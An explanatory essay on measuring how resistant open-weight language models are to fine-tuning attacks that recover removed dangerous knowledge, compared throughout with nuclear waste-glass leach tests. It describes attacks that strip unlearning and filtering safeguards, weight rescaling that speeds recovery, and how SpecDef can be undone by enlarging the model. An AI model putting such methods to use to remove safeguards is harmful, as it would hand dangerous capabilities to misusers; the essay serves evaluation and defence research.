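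They then tested six of the defences on four models, using the same attack at three training speeds. Each of the 72 runs made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the team measured the model at 21 points during each run. Every defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On one model, at the highest speed, the final harmfulness scores of all six defended versions were within 0.013 of the undefended version's. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some runs the model lost general ability as it became harmful.

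Zloczower and colleagues therefore plot harmfulness and ability against the length of the attack, and call the results cost curves. They also cite older advice on testing machine learning defences: double the length of an attack and check that the longer attack does no better. A leach test for weights could do the same and report the whole curve, with a standard stopping point for comparisons.

### Unequal budgets

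Published attacks have varied widely in length. O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 steps and compared it with those in ten earlier papers that had used fine-tuning to draw out biological knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The longest attack in each earlier paper ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and in four of them it was 20 steps or fewer.

The ranking depends on whether one counts steps or examples, because a step can process one example or more than a hundred. The last column below is the product of the other two. It is an upper limit, since a paper's longest run may not have used its largest number of examples per step.

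| Paper | Most steps | Most examples per step | Most examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards* (TAR) | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues ran the most steps of any earlier paper but processed the fewest examples in this table. The step counts are also open to dispute. The comparison lists 500 for TAR, but Qi and colleagues report that its developers claimed resistance for up to 5,000. These figures measure only how long the attacks ran, and some attacks succeeded well before the end.

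Unequal budgets may help explain why developers and outsiders disagree about how well defences work. Casper and colleagues know of no outside test in which a defence resisted more than several hundred fine-tuning steps, though they say developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

Computation would be a better common unit than steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes it for attacks that use only prompts. In its example, attacks succeed every time against two models, but one takes ten times as much computation to break, so the success rate alone makes them look equally unsafe. Computation would also work as a unit for fine-tuning, but it doesn't include the work of finding training data. A useful result would therefore give data and computation separately.

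### What counts as recovery?

Testers need several question formats because a model can fail one and pass another. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, five models stopped refusing under attack but then named the right film director in at most 46% of cases. When the models had to choose from four names, they ranked the right one first 94 to 99% of the time, although the two tests used different questions.

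Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues showed three models the answer options for 1,273 WMDP biology questions without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for the same 405. Their strictly filtered model scored 49% on those 405 and 35% on the rest. An attack on the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when they had to rate each answer separately. The team suspects that the attack taught the models exam technique rather than biology.

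Taking the highest score over all formats, as in the inequality, is cautious. It would sometimes fail a model for guessing well, so testers should leave out questions like those 405. They should also check that a low score doesn't just come from unfamiliarity with the format. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both improved by only about two percentage points on the harder biology questions, so the filtered model's low score came from knowing less.

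### Normalisation and reference models

The nearest equivalent of the PCT's normalisation is a ratio that Proud and Fram use, the share of the lost performance that an attack restores:

**recovered share = (A − R) / (O − R)**

Here O is the original score, R is the score after removal and A is the score after the attack. If unlearning lowers a score from 90% to 40% and an attack raises it to 85%, the attack has restored 45 of the 50 lost points, or 90%.

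The ratio is useful for comparing attacks on one model but can mislead as a pass mark. Suppose a weaker edit lowers the score only from 90% to 80%, and an attack again raises it to 85%. The recovered share is 50%, which looks much better, although the attacker ends up with an equally capable model. The inequality avoids this problem because it limits the final score.

With data filtering there is no original score, because the released model never learned the subject, so Glarou and Jaggi trained an unfiltered model of each size for comparison. That is affordable at a billion parameters, but the developer of a leading model is unlikely to pay for a second one just to run a test. The developer would have to use an older unfiltered model or a fixed exam score instead.

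A test of weights also needs controls, like the reference glass in the PCT. One such control is a model that the attack should be able to break. Proud and Fram chose not to attack the models from one of their experiments because the same attacks had restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had removed. If an attack can't undo a weak safeguard, its failure against a stronger one is little evidence that the stronger one works.

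Another useful control is to run the attack on a model that never had the knowledge, which shows how much the attack itself adds. In a small model, Proud and Fram reset the stored values that represent certain names, and its recall of facts associated with those names fell to 6%. Copying in the values from another model raised recall to 82%. But the same procedure raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained without those names, so the copied values themselves contained many of the facts.

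Testers should also check that a resistant model can still learn other things. Proud and Fram tried to teach eight invented facts to models that had seemed to resist recovery. These models learned five of the facts, compared with six for the unedited model.

### A worked recovery cost

DETER shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Undoing the protection in its largest model took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone. However, the attack used 2.09 million tokens, only 0.01% of the 20.6 billion (about 20 per parameter) on which Glarou and Jaggi had trained the model.

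The attack also takes very little computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations for this attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models at about 558 trillion operations per second on each chip. At that speed the attack would take 23 seconds on one chip, though short jobs usually run less efficiently. The figure of 2.09 million tokens assumes the best settings that Glarou and Jaggi found, so an attacker without those settings would use more tokens on failed attempts.

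This is not comparable with the 305 million tokens that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, for the reasons shown in the table.

| | DETER | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medicine | Biology covered by WMDP |
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Original training | 20.6 billion tokens | 550 billion tokens |
| End point | Predicts medical articles as well as an unfiltered model | None; the attack stopped at a fixed length |
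| Fine-tuning | 2.09 million tokens | 305 million tokens |
| Share of original training | 0.010% | 0.055% |
| Estimated computation | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations |

The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 146 times as many tokens and about 1,000 times as much computation, but was only 5.5 times larger as a share of the original training. It trained on its text twice, so an attacker would have to collect only half as many tokens as the attack used.

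None of these ratios shows which model is harder to undo, because one figure is the number of tokens needed to reach a target and the other is the length of an attack that ended without a reported recovery. Both studies also tested document filtering, with results of 0.10 million tokens in one and more than 305 million in the other. This 3,000-fold gap probably comes more from the tests than from the filters. If both teams had also attacked a shared reference model, they could at least have compared their results with a common benchmark, as glass producers do with EA glass.

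### Harmless stand-ins

Nuclear laboratories do much of their testing on non-radioactive glass because it is safer and cheaper to handle. AI researchers have similar reasons for testing removal methods on medicine, geography or Perl. Testing on a dangerous subject would mean collecting dangerous material, and publishing a successful attack could help others repeat it.

The nuclear laboratories could justify using stand-in glass because they had also tested real waste glass and found that radiation made little difference. Nobody has published an equivalent check for stand-in subjects. Researchers would need to apply the same safeguard to a stand-in subject and a dangerous one, attack both in the same way, and compare the effort needed to recover each, across several models and safeguards. A trusted laboratory could do this privately and publish only the ratios.

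Boron works as an indicator because no radioactive element leaves the glass faster. A stand-in could play the same role if it were reliably as easy to recover as the dangerous capability, or easier.

Results so far suggest that a test on one subject cannot stand in for a test on another. Proud and Fram reached their Perl target reliably only when they edited a single layer. For facts about film directors, every choice of layers they tried removed the target without excessive damage in at least two runs out of five. A developer who had practised on film facts would have been too optimistic about Perl, and might be similarly wrong about weapons knowledge.

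Dangerous projects also involve long sequences of steps, while most stand-ins are separate facts or short programs. Even WMDP, the closest of the common stand-ins, tests factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may also depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using software tools. A stand-in for those abilities would need to be a whole project, such as a harmless laboratory procedure that a model has to plan and troubleshoot.

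### Have two laboratories ever got the same answer?

Qi and colleagues came closest to a reproduction when they re-examined TAR and RepNoise. Using the RepNoise developers' weights, code and data, they obtained the published result as long as they removed all randomness from the attack. They then shuffled the training data and ran the attack five times. The published figure was within the range of their results, but at two of the training speeds the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. TAR had the same problem. Changing the training software or the wording of the test prompts could also change whether a defence appeared to work.

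Repeat runs of the Product Consistency Test (PCT) agree so closely that an average describes them well. Results from fine-tuning attacks can vary so much that successful attacks don't show up in the average, and an attacker can repeat an attack until it works. A test of weights should therefore report the most successful attack from many runs.

A second suite, *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), can be roughly compared with TamperBench. It fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and measured them every 100. At each point it multiplied the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong by the model's average score on three general exams, then combined the results into one score for the whole attack. A model that resists the attack for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that fails after 50.

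TAR badly damaged the model it protects in both suites. It came last in TamperTest, and in TamperBench it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The suites otherwise measure different things, so scores from one can't be used to confirm scores from the other.

TamperTest's ranking is also hard to interpret. Another defended Llama model scored 0.321 and a similar undefended one scored 0.316, a gap too small to mean much when each exam had only 100 questions. An undefended model with 1.7 billion parameters came second overall, perhaps partly because a small model knows less biology to begin with, which the formula counts as safety.

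Results can also depend on the grader. Hossain and colleagues scored their results with two versions of StrongREJECT. After malicious attacks, one undefended Llama model averaged 0.85 with one version and 0.76 with the other, a bigger difference than most of the defences made.

A trial between laboratories could separate these sources of error, much as the glass trial did. The organisers would send every laboratory the same weights, attack software and reference models. They would also send a few models that had already been attacked, which the laboratories would only grade, as the Materials Characterization Center sent out a solution of known composition. Differences between the laboratories' scores for those models would come from the grading, and any further differences in scores for the models they attacked themselves would come from the attacks.

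Developers would also have to start running such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

### Safe ratings

Until laboratories can agree on a score, a narrower claim may be more realistic. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings used for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or a longer attack.

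A rating for weights could take the same form. For example, a model might be rated as staying below 30% on a medical exam under nine listed attacks, each using up to 300 million tokens of public text and a stated amount of computation. Buyers of safes can use such a rating because they know roughly how long a burglar will have before someone arrives, but a person with downloaded weights has no time limit.

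The rating would therefore need to state how much data, money and skill an attack requires, as well as how much time. Skill is the hardest of these to measure, and attackers already need less of it because software such as TamperBench's can search for the best attack settings automatically.

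## Can any measurement at release guarantee slow recovery?

No known measurement at release can guarantee slow recovery. Attacking a model gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to recover a dangerous capability, and a guarantee would require a lower limit that also covers attacks nobody has tried. Measuring how much information about the dangerous subject remains in the model, which unlearning and filtering both aim to remove, can't provide that guarantee either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can contain no such information and still recover the capability in a single training step.

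### Recovery time and certificates

Rosati and colleagues define recovery time for one fully specified attack, consisting of a training method, the weights it may change, and the data it uses. Recovery time is the smallest number of updates (adjustments of the weights) after which the model's average loss on that data falls to a chosen threshold. If the loss never reaches that threshold, the recovery time is infinite.

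A certificate is a lower limit on recovery time, calculated from something a tester can measure in the released model:

**C(m(θ)) ≤ T(θ; a), for every attack a in the attack family**

Here θ is the released weights, m(θ) is the measurement, C converts the measurement into a number of updates, and T(θ; a) is the recovery time under attack a.

Suppose a certificate states that recovering a capability takes at least 5,000 updates with any of 200 training methods. If one of those methods succeeds after 4,000 updates on any model the certificate covers, the certificate is false. Certifying a minimum of one update is useless, because every model that starts above the threshold needs at least one.

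Recovery time does not measure the money or computation an attacker spends on each update, or on anything done to the model before training. A guarantee about money or computation would have to include both.

### What zero information means

Deeb and Roger's strict definition of unlearning uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps you predict another. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a training example is labelled "yes" or "no". If the label can always be worked out from the trained weights, the mutual information between the two is one bit. If the weights contain no information about the label, it is zero, and nobody who studies them can do better than guess.

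Rosati and colleagues apply this to filtering by asking how much the weights reveal about the documents the developer left out. With a perfect filter, the weights reveal nothing about them, provided the remaining documents are independent of the missing ones. For unlearning, they ask how much the model's internal activations reveal about the right answers. If the activations reveal nothing, no method of reading them can extract the answers. This condition is much stricter than requiring the model to fail an exam or to defeat the simple classifiers that researchers often train to look for leftover knowledge.

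However, neither quantity measures how easily the model could learn the subject with the help of everything else it knows.

### The same outputs from different weights

A network can produce exactly the same outputs with different weights. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, halves every input whether a = 0.5 and b = 1 or a = 5 and b = 0.1.

We now train both versions to turn 1 into 1, using half the squared error as the loss. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. With a step size of 0.01, one update raises the first version's output from 0.5 to about 0.506 and the second's to about 0.625. The second output moves 20 times as far because the large weight a magnifies any change in b.

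Anyone can convert one version into the other, so both contain the same information. A certificate based only on information must therefore give both the same minimum recovery time, and that minimum must hold for the faster version. In general, such a certificate can never guarantee more than the recovery time of the fastest version with the same outputs.

A certificate could still be useful if removing the information made even the fastest version slow. Rosati and colleagues rule that out with an example.

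### Zero information and one step

The model in the example has a single weight, a, and outputs a·x. The input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer y always equals x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is 0 for both inputs and reveals nothing about the right answer.

An attacker then trains it on one example, in which x and y are both −1:

1. The loss is ½(a·x − y)², which is 0.5 at the start.
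2. Its slope with respect to a is (a·x − y)·x = (0 + 1)·(−1) = −1.
3. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0 − 1·(−1) = 1.

The model now gives the right answer for −1. It also gives the right answer for +1, which the attacker never showed it.

A perfect filter would not prevent this. Suppose the model has other weights for a useful skill, and the developer trains only those, on safe data, while *a* stays at 0. The weights contain no information about the excluded data, but the attack still takes one update and leaves the useful skill intact. So if the attack family includes ordinary gradient descent, no certificate based on either kind of information can guarantee for every model that recovery takes more than one update.

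The example is artificial and does not show how quickly a real filtered model would recover. In it, recovery is immediate because the input already contains the answer in a form the model can pass straight through. Experiments are needed to determine how far a language model's general knowledge plays the same role for a subject absent from its training data.

The order of training can also change recovery time without changing how much information the weights hold. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway to the label of the next example. A coin toss sets one example's label to +1 or −1, and all the other labels are 0. The weight ends at ±0.5 if the coin-toss example comes last, and at ±0.0625 if three others follow it. Its sign reveals the result of the toss in both cases, but the second model can take longer to retrain because its weight starts further from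 the label.

Rosati and colleagues saw a similar trend in a language model with 160 million parameters, which tended to recover a task faster when it had been trained on that task later. They did not measure the information in that model, so only the mathematical example shows that the information stayed the same.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the idea on two of O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* models, the strictly filtered one and the unfiltered one. They rescaled some of the weights without changing the models' outputs. This took one pass through those weights and needed no data or training. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 updates on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and kept 100 others for testing.

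| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling completely removed the filtered model's disadvantage. The unfiltered model, whose pretraining data covered the subject, became the slowest of the four after rescaling, even though rescaling removed none of its knowledge. Someone who compared only the recovery speeds of the two rescaled models could easily mistake the unfiltered model for the filtered one.

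The paper suggests that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for such changes, but this goes further than the experiment supports. Accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorisation. On the held-out questions, rescaling closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap, leaving 6. But each held-out question is worth a whole point, and each model had only three runs, which differed only in the order of the training questions.

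The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers did not try to speed up the unfiltered model. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model. Some of the improvement may also come from better exam technique.

The attack was also very short. O'Brien and colleagues had trained for 10,000 steps on scientific text in four runs. Two runs changed all the weights, and the other two changed a small set of added weights. Rosati and colleagues used about a thirty-fourth as many updates, trained on exam questions, and used only plain gradient descent, the method for which their theory is exact. They did not repeat the longer attack on rescaled models, so its results are still valid for the models as released.

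A smaller experiment found a bigger effect in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that had been made to unlearn how to tell two categories of news apart. The saved model relearned this in 280 updates, but needed only 25 after a change that left its behaviour at release identical. This was a single run, and the unlearning had not removed all the information.

The evidence is strong enough that testers should change how they measure recovery time. A test that attacks the weights only as the developer saved them can badly overestimate how long recovery takes, and a developer could lengthen the measured time by rescaling the weights. Testers should first look for the equivalent version of the weights that allows the fastest recovery. Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on certification, and accept that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack.

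### How the filtering researchers see it now

None of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers appears to have responded directly to the paper. When their study came out, co-author Stephen Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The one-step example shows the weakness in that reasoning, because a model can have no information about something and still have a good basis for learning it.

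The study's first author, O'Brien (2026), has since written on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. He worries that the paper gave a "too rosy" picture and thinks it should have emphasised more how filtering fails. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

He also thinks it was short-sighted to play down attacks that supply the missing text on the grounds that anyone who can find the text can read it. He can write code himself, but AI systems that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. A capable model could similarly help someone who already has all the relevant papers.

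### Guarantees about the speed of training

To guarantee slow recovery, a certificate would have to limit how much progress an attack can make throughout training. According to Rosati and colleagues, this means controlling how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, how large the attacker's steps can be, and how the response changes as the model learns. Measuring the response at release is not enough, because training alters it. Their paper proves only that recovery is fast under certain conditions, by setting a maximum on the number of updates an attack needs.

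Most attempts at a guarantee rely on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. In a sharply curved valley, a large step overshoots the bottom and can leave the model worse off than before, so training has to take small steps. A standard result for gradient descent is:

**‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ₀, θₜ | weights at the start and after t updates |
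| θ* | weights at which the attacker's loss is lowest |
| κ | condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest |

A high condition number doesn't guarantee a slow attack, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance. If κ is 1,000, the right-hand side takes 693 updates to halve, but the actual distance can shrink much faster. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. If the attacker's goal lies entirely in the steep direction, a step size of 1/1,000 reaches it in one update.

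*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* uses this weakness to argue that a high condition number is necessary for slow recovery but not sufficient. It also derives lower bounds on the remaining loss, which a certificate would need. These bounds hold only if the loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature between two positive values everywhere, which is unrealistic for a large language model. They also depend on how steep the loss is at each later point in training, so a developer cannot calculate them from the released weights alone.

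The paper's method is therefore designed both to raise the condition number and to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights. Flatness alone would be a poor defence, because an attacker can take larger steps across a flat surface. High curvature in some other direction might prevent those larger steps, but the paper's evidence that the combination works comes from experiments.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) instead blocks the training signal from harmful examples. It acknowledges that this safeguard can also fail once some harmful examples escape the block, so a guarantee would need proof that an attacker cannot find any that do.

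### A defence that worked until attackers adapted

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, sought to slow fine-tuning after release by increasing the curvature of the loss. They rejected two alternatives. Moving the weights far from any harmful solution is difficult because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks. The other alternative was to leave the model in a dip in the loss that gradient descent cannot escape, but such dips are rare and extremely hard to find, and an attacker can get out of them by adding random noise to training.

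Their method, SpecDef, greatly magnifies the effect of some layers and adds other layers that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay almost the same. Fine-tuning at normal learning rates then breaks the model, and steps small enough to avoid this are too small to teach it anything. Changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took less than 15 seconds.

The researchers applied SpecDef to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone unlearning, then tried to retrain it on biology at five speeds. With a magnification of 10,000, every run broke the model before it relearned the subject. Before the attack, scores on general exams had changed by about a point or less. With each of the earlier defences they tested, the model reached 60% on the biology questions at one or more speeds. At the highest speed, this took about 126 updates for the filtered *Deep Ignorance*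 model, compared with 23 for RMU and 66 for TAR, though *Deep Ignorance* used a different base model from the others.

SpecDef blocks harmless as well as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to publish weights. Setting it too weakly can also speed up recovery, because the slopes become larger while training remains stable. A July 2026 follow-up, which Rosati and colleagues cite in their October paper, seeks guarantees for particular kinds of data, again under stated assumptions about the attack.

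The more serious problem is that a knowledgeable attacker can undo the protection. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the defender has magnified a layer's effect to M, an attacker can reduce it to the kth root of M by making the model about k times larger. A magnification of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size, and to 100 in one three times the size. The defender can choose a larger M, but the model size the attacker needs to reduce it to a given level grows only with the logarithm of M.

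They confirmed this on a small model with 360 million parameters, in which they had protected all the layers:

| Magnification | Size needed to undo it, relative to the protected model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

Even at the highest setting, the attack needed only 9.3 GB of memory, up from 1.6 GB, and each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. For a very large model, a tenfold increase in size could put the attack out of reach of most individuals, but not of a government or a large company.

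The proof assumes that the network's other components behave smoothly and that its inputs are bounded, which the researchers consider standard. Under those assumptions, only changes to the weights can raise the curvature without limit, and an attacker can reverse the effect of such changes. The researchers conclude that slowing gradient descent can help prevent accidental damage to a model's safeguards but cannot secure it against a determined attacker. They suggest looking instead at special hardware, encryption, and ways of compiling a model so that people can run it but not easily retrain it. None of these can yet guarantee slow recovery for weights that anyone can copy.

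### Is there a lower limit for weights?

The forward rate is such a limit for glass, but it applies per square metre of surface, so glass has its own version of the rescaling problem. A gram of waste glass has a surface of about 3 cm² as a single cube and about 200 cm² as the grains used in the PCT. Crushing the cube into these grains leaves its composition unchanged but makes the glass dissolve about 65 times faster at first, so composition alone cannot guarantee slow release either.

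A safety assessor can handle this by measuring the glass's surface and allowing for the worst plausible cracking, because groundwater does not grind glass into powder. But someone who has a model's weights can rewrite them in whatever form learns fastest, so a comparable limit for weights would have to cover every form they could be rewritten in and every training method in the attack family.

No such limit is known, even for budgets far below the cost of training from scratch. Rosati and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights. Their October result removed one possible basis for a guarantee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, also reports resistance only as experimental results, such as the number of fine-tuning steps a method survived.

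The resources needed to train a model from scratch are an upper limit on those needed for recovery, since an attacker who has them does not need the released model. There is little reason to expect recovery to take that much. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, a pretrained model that had never been trained to tell the news categories apart learned to do so in about 75 updates, while a model with random weights still had not learned to after 1,000. Most of the advantage came from general knowledge of language, which a developer would want to keep.

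If removal leaves no information in the weights about a set of unrelated facts, it guarantees that an attacker has to supply those facts, however quickly the model then learns them. This guarantee is very weak for published knowledge, since the answers to 1,000 unrelated four-option questions contain only 2,000 bits (250 bytes) of information. It would be more valuable for secret or unwritten knowledge, because the attacker would have to obtain it before training could begin.

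## Where does the comparison break?

The comparison breaks mainly because people, unlike groundwater, can choose how to attack. A fixed test is therefore much better at predicting how glass will behave than how long a safeguard in a model's weights will last. The table lists this and five other differences, starting with the one that undermines most of the comparison.

| Difference | What it removes from the comparison | Where it matters less |
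|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose their methods | A fixed test as a prediction of future resistance | Accidental damage and unskilled users |
| Anyone can copy weights and share a successful attack | The other barriers around the glass | Weights in secure storage |
| Attacks get cheaper, while radioactivity decays | A result that stays valid | Cases where a delay gives defenders time |
| Models can learn what they never held | A fixed amount of material to measure against | Safeguards far cheaper to undo than a new model is to train |
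| People want to adapt models | A product that can be inert | Users who only run the model |
| Dangerous knowledge is also useful | The freedom to treat all of the hazard as waste | Narrow subjects that few users need |

### Attackers look for the cheapest method

Publishing the Product Consistency Test (PCT) does not make groundwater more corrosive, but an attacker can read the test that a model passed, try methods the test left out, and keep whichever works best.

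This affects whether the average or the worst outcome matters more. The US regulations for the proposed Yucca Mountain repository in Nevada, published in the eCFR as *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards*, base compliance on the arithmetic mean of the projected doses. Assessments leave out events with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a given year. For the first 10,000 years, the limit is 0.15 mSv a year. Suppose assessors simulate ten equally likely futures, and one year's dose is 0.05 mSv in nine of them and 0.6 mSv in the other. The mean is 0.105 mSv, so the repository complies, even though the dose in one future is four times the limit. Using the mean is defensible because nobody is trying to bring about the repository's worst future.

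Suppose there are ten ways to recover a capability from a model, nine of which cost $1 million and one of which costs $100. The mean cost is about $900,000, but an attacker who knows the right method spends only $100. An attacker who doesn't know it can try each method in turn, spending up to $100 on each, and will succeed for at most $1,000.

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a study from Apple, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) likewise judge a protected model by the least effort needed to adapt it, including any failed trials needed to find good settings. They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they judge a cipher. Testers can never be sure that they have found the method requiring the least effort, so a passing result is weaker evidence for weights than for glass.

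The developer also has to act first. Zloczower and colleagues reject the idea that a developer could simply train the defence for longer, because the attacker sees the released weights before choosing a budget. In their experiments, most of the defences wore down even under attacks that were not tailored to them.

Many people who weaken a model's safeguards are not looking for gaps in them. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety regime", where the concern is accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer service records will probably use standard software and settings. A fixed test can represent both that company and an unskilled person following a published recipe fairly well, so something like a leach test could be useful for predicting what happens in these cases. However, the prediction for unskilled attackers would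 hold only until somebody published a better recipe.

### One success can serve everyone

Waste glass has other barriers around it. In the Swiss design in Nagra's *How the Repository Works* (2025), a thick steel canister encloses the waste for at least 1,000 years. Once the canister leaks, bentonite clay packed around it in the tunnel holds back radioactive substances. The surrounding rock is not needed as a barrier for the first several thousand years. Nuclear Waste Services' *The multi-barrier approach* shows a similar British arrangement of glass, metal, clay and rock. OECD-NEA (2020) states that the safety case for disposal cannot rely on a single barrier.

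Unlike buried nuclear waste, downloaded weights have no canister or rock around them, so a safeguard in the weights has to provide all the containment. A level of resistance that is adequate when there are other barriers may be far too low without them.

The comparison also breaks down in how failures spread. If one canister in 1,000 leaks early, the other 999 still hold their waste, but a single person who recovers a capability can publish the altered model for others to download. A recovery that costs $1 million works out at $100 per person if 10,000 people use the result.

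Sakamoto and colleagues' defence rebuilds parts of a model so that fine-tuning costs more. They regard the most important threat to it as an attacker who converts those parts back to their ordinary form and shares the result. They found that this conversion costs about as much as applying the defence. That might deter someone with a single task in mind, but a group could split the cost, and a wealthy attacker could pay it for everyone.

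This difference is much smaller for weights that a developer keeps private. Secure storage, customer checks and monitoring are outer barriers, and removing a capability adds protection in case they fail. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues made this argument early on in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), describing safety in the model's parameters as a "last line of defense". They pointed to Llama, whose weights leaked online even though Meta had restricted access.

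Developers can also keep some outer barriers for a while by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe giving access to a small group first, or keeping some of the model's layers on the developer's servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this is for large ones. These barriers disappear once the developer releases all the weights.

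Recovering a model's dangerous knowledge is not always enough to cause harm. A person who recovers its knowledge of biology still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas someone who recovers its hacking capability may need only a computer and an internet connection.

### Radioactivity falls, but attacks get cheaper

Delay solves much of the problem with radioactive waste because it decays. After 300 years, about a thousandth of the caesium-137 remains. Nagra expects most of the waste's radioactivity to have decayed before the rock is needed to contain what remains.

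Attacks on model weights become cheaper over time. Suppose the computation for an attack costs $1 million when a model is released, and the price of computation halves every two years. The same attack would cost about $31,000 after ten years and less than $1,000 after twenty. Better methods would reduce the cost further.

The Yucca Mountain assessment covers a million years, but the rules require the Department of Energy to assume that human knowledge and technology stay as they were when it applied for a licence. It must also assume that a single crew drills into the waste while looking for water, using today's common methods. These are reasonable simplifications for a repository, where the main processes are geological and nobody can predict distant societies. Assuming fixed technology would undermine a test of how hard it is to recover capabilities from model weights, because progress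 in computing and attack methods is one of the main reasons that recovery gets easier.

Nuclear material can also become harder to protect over time, since spent fuel becomes easier to steal as it ages. Governments can compensate by adding guards, but a developer can't add safeguards to weights that other people have already downloaded.

Even temporary protection can be worthwhile, because a few years might be enough to develop a vaccine or fix software flaws that a model could exploit. If other open-weight models have the same capability after two years, making the safeguard last longer than that would add little.

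These benefits depend on calendar time, but most experiments measure delay in training steps. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Extending recovery from a minute to an hour would not give anyone time to develop a vaccine. A safeguard could still delay attackers by months if they needed that long to find a workable method or collect the data, but tests that supply both don't measure this delay.

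### A model can learn what it never held

A canister cannot release more caesium than the plant put into it, so a leach test has a maximum of 100%. The equivalent measure for a model is the share of the lost capability that an attack recovers, and this can exceed 100%. Suppose a model scores 60% on a medical exam, unlearning reduces this to 25%, and an attacker raises it to 80% by training the model on new textbooks. The attack adds 55 points after a loss of 35, a recovered share of 157%.

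It can also be hard to tell recovery from new learning. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. The model was released before the benchmark existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors. Its score still improved significantly on questions about authors left out of the fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to misleading patterns in the questions. A tester who treated all improvement as recovered knowledge would wrongly conclude that the model had already known the answers.

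Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little new information to the model as possible. An experiment in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) separates recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, much as Deeb and Roger's test does. A model that had unlearned five topics was retrained on two of them. Even after 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. The retraining recovered little beyond the information it supplied, although 60 questions is a small sample.

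This distinction helps show whether a removal method worked, but it matters much less for judging the danger. An attacker who wants a model that knows virology has no reason to care whether the knowledge was hidden in the weights or came from a textbook. A test meant to inform a release decision should therefore measure the total effort needed to reach the dangerous level by either route.

A model with a search tool can also look up knowledge it lacks without further training. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, so Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a subject might be worse at searching it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

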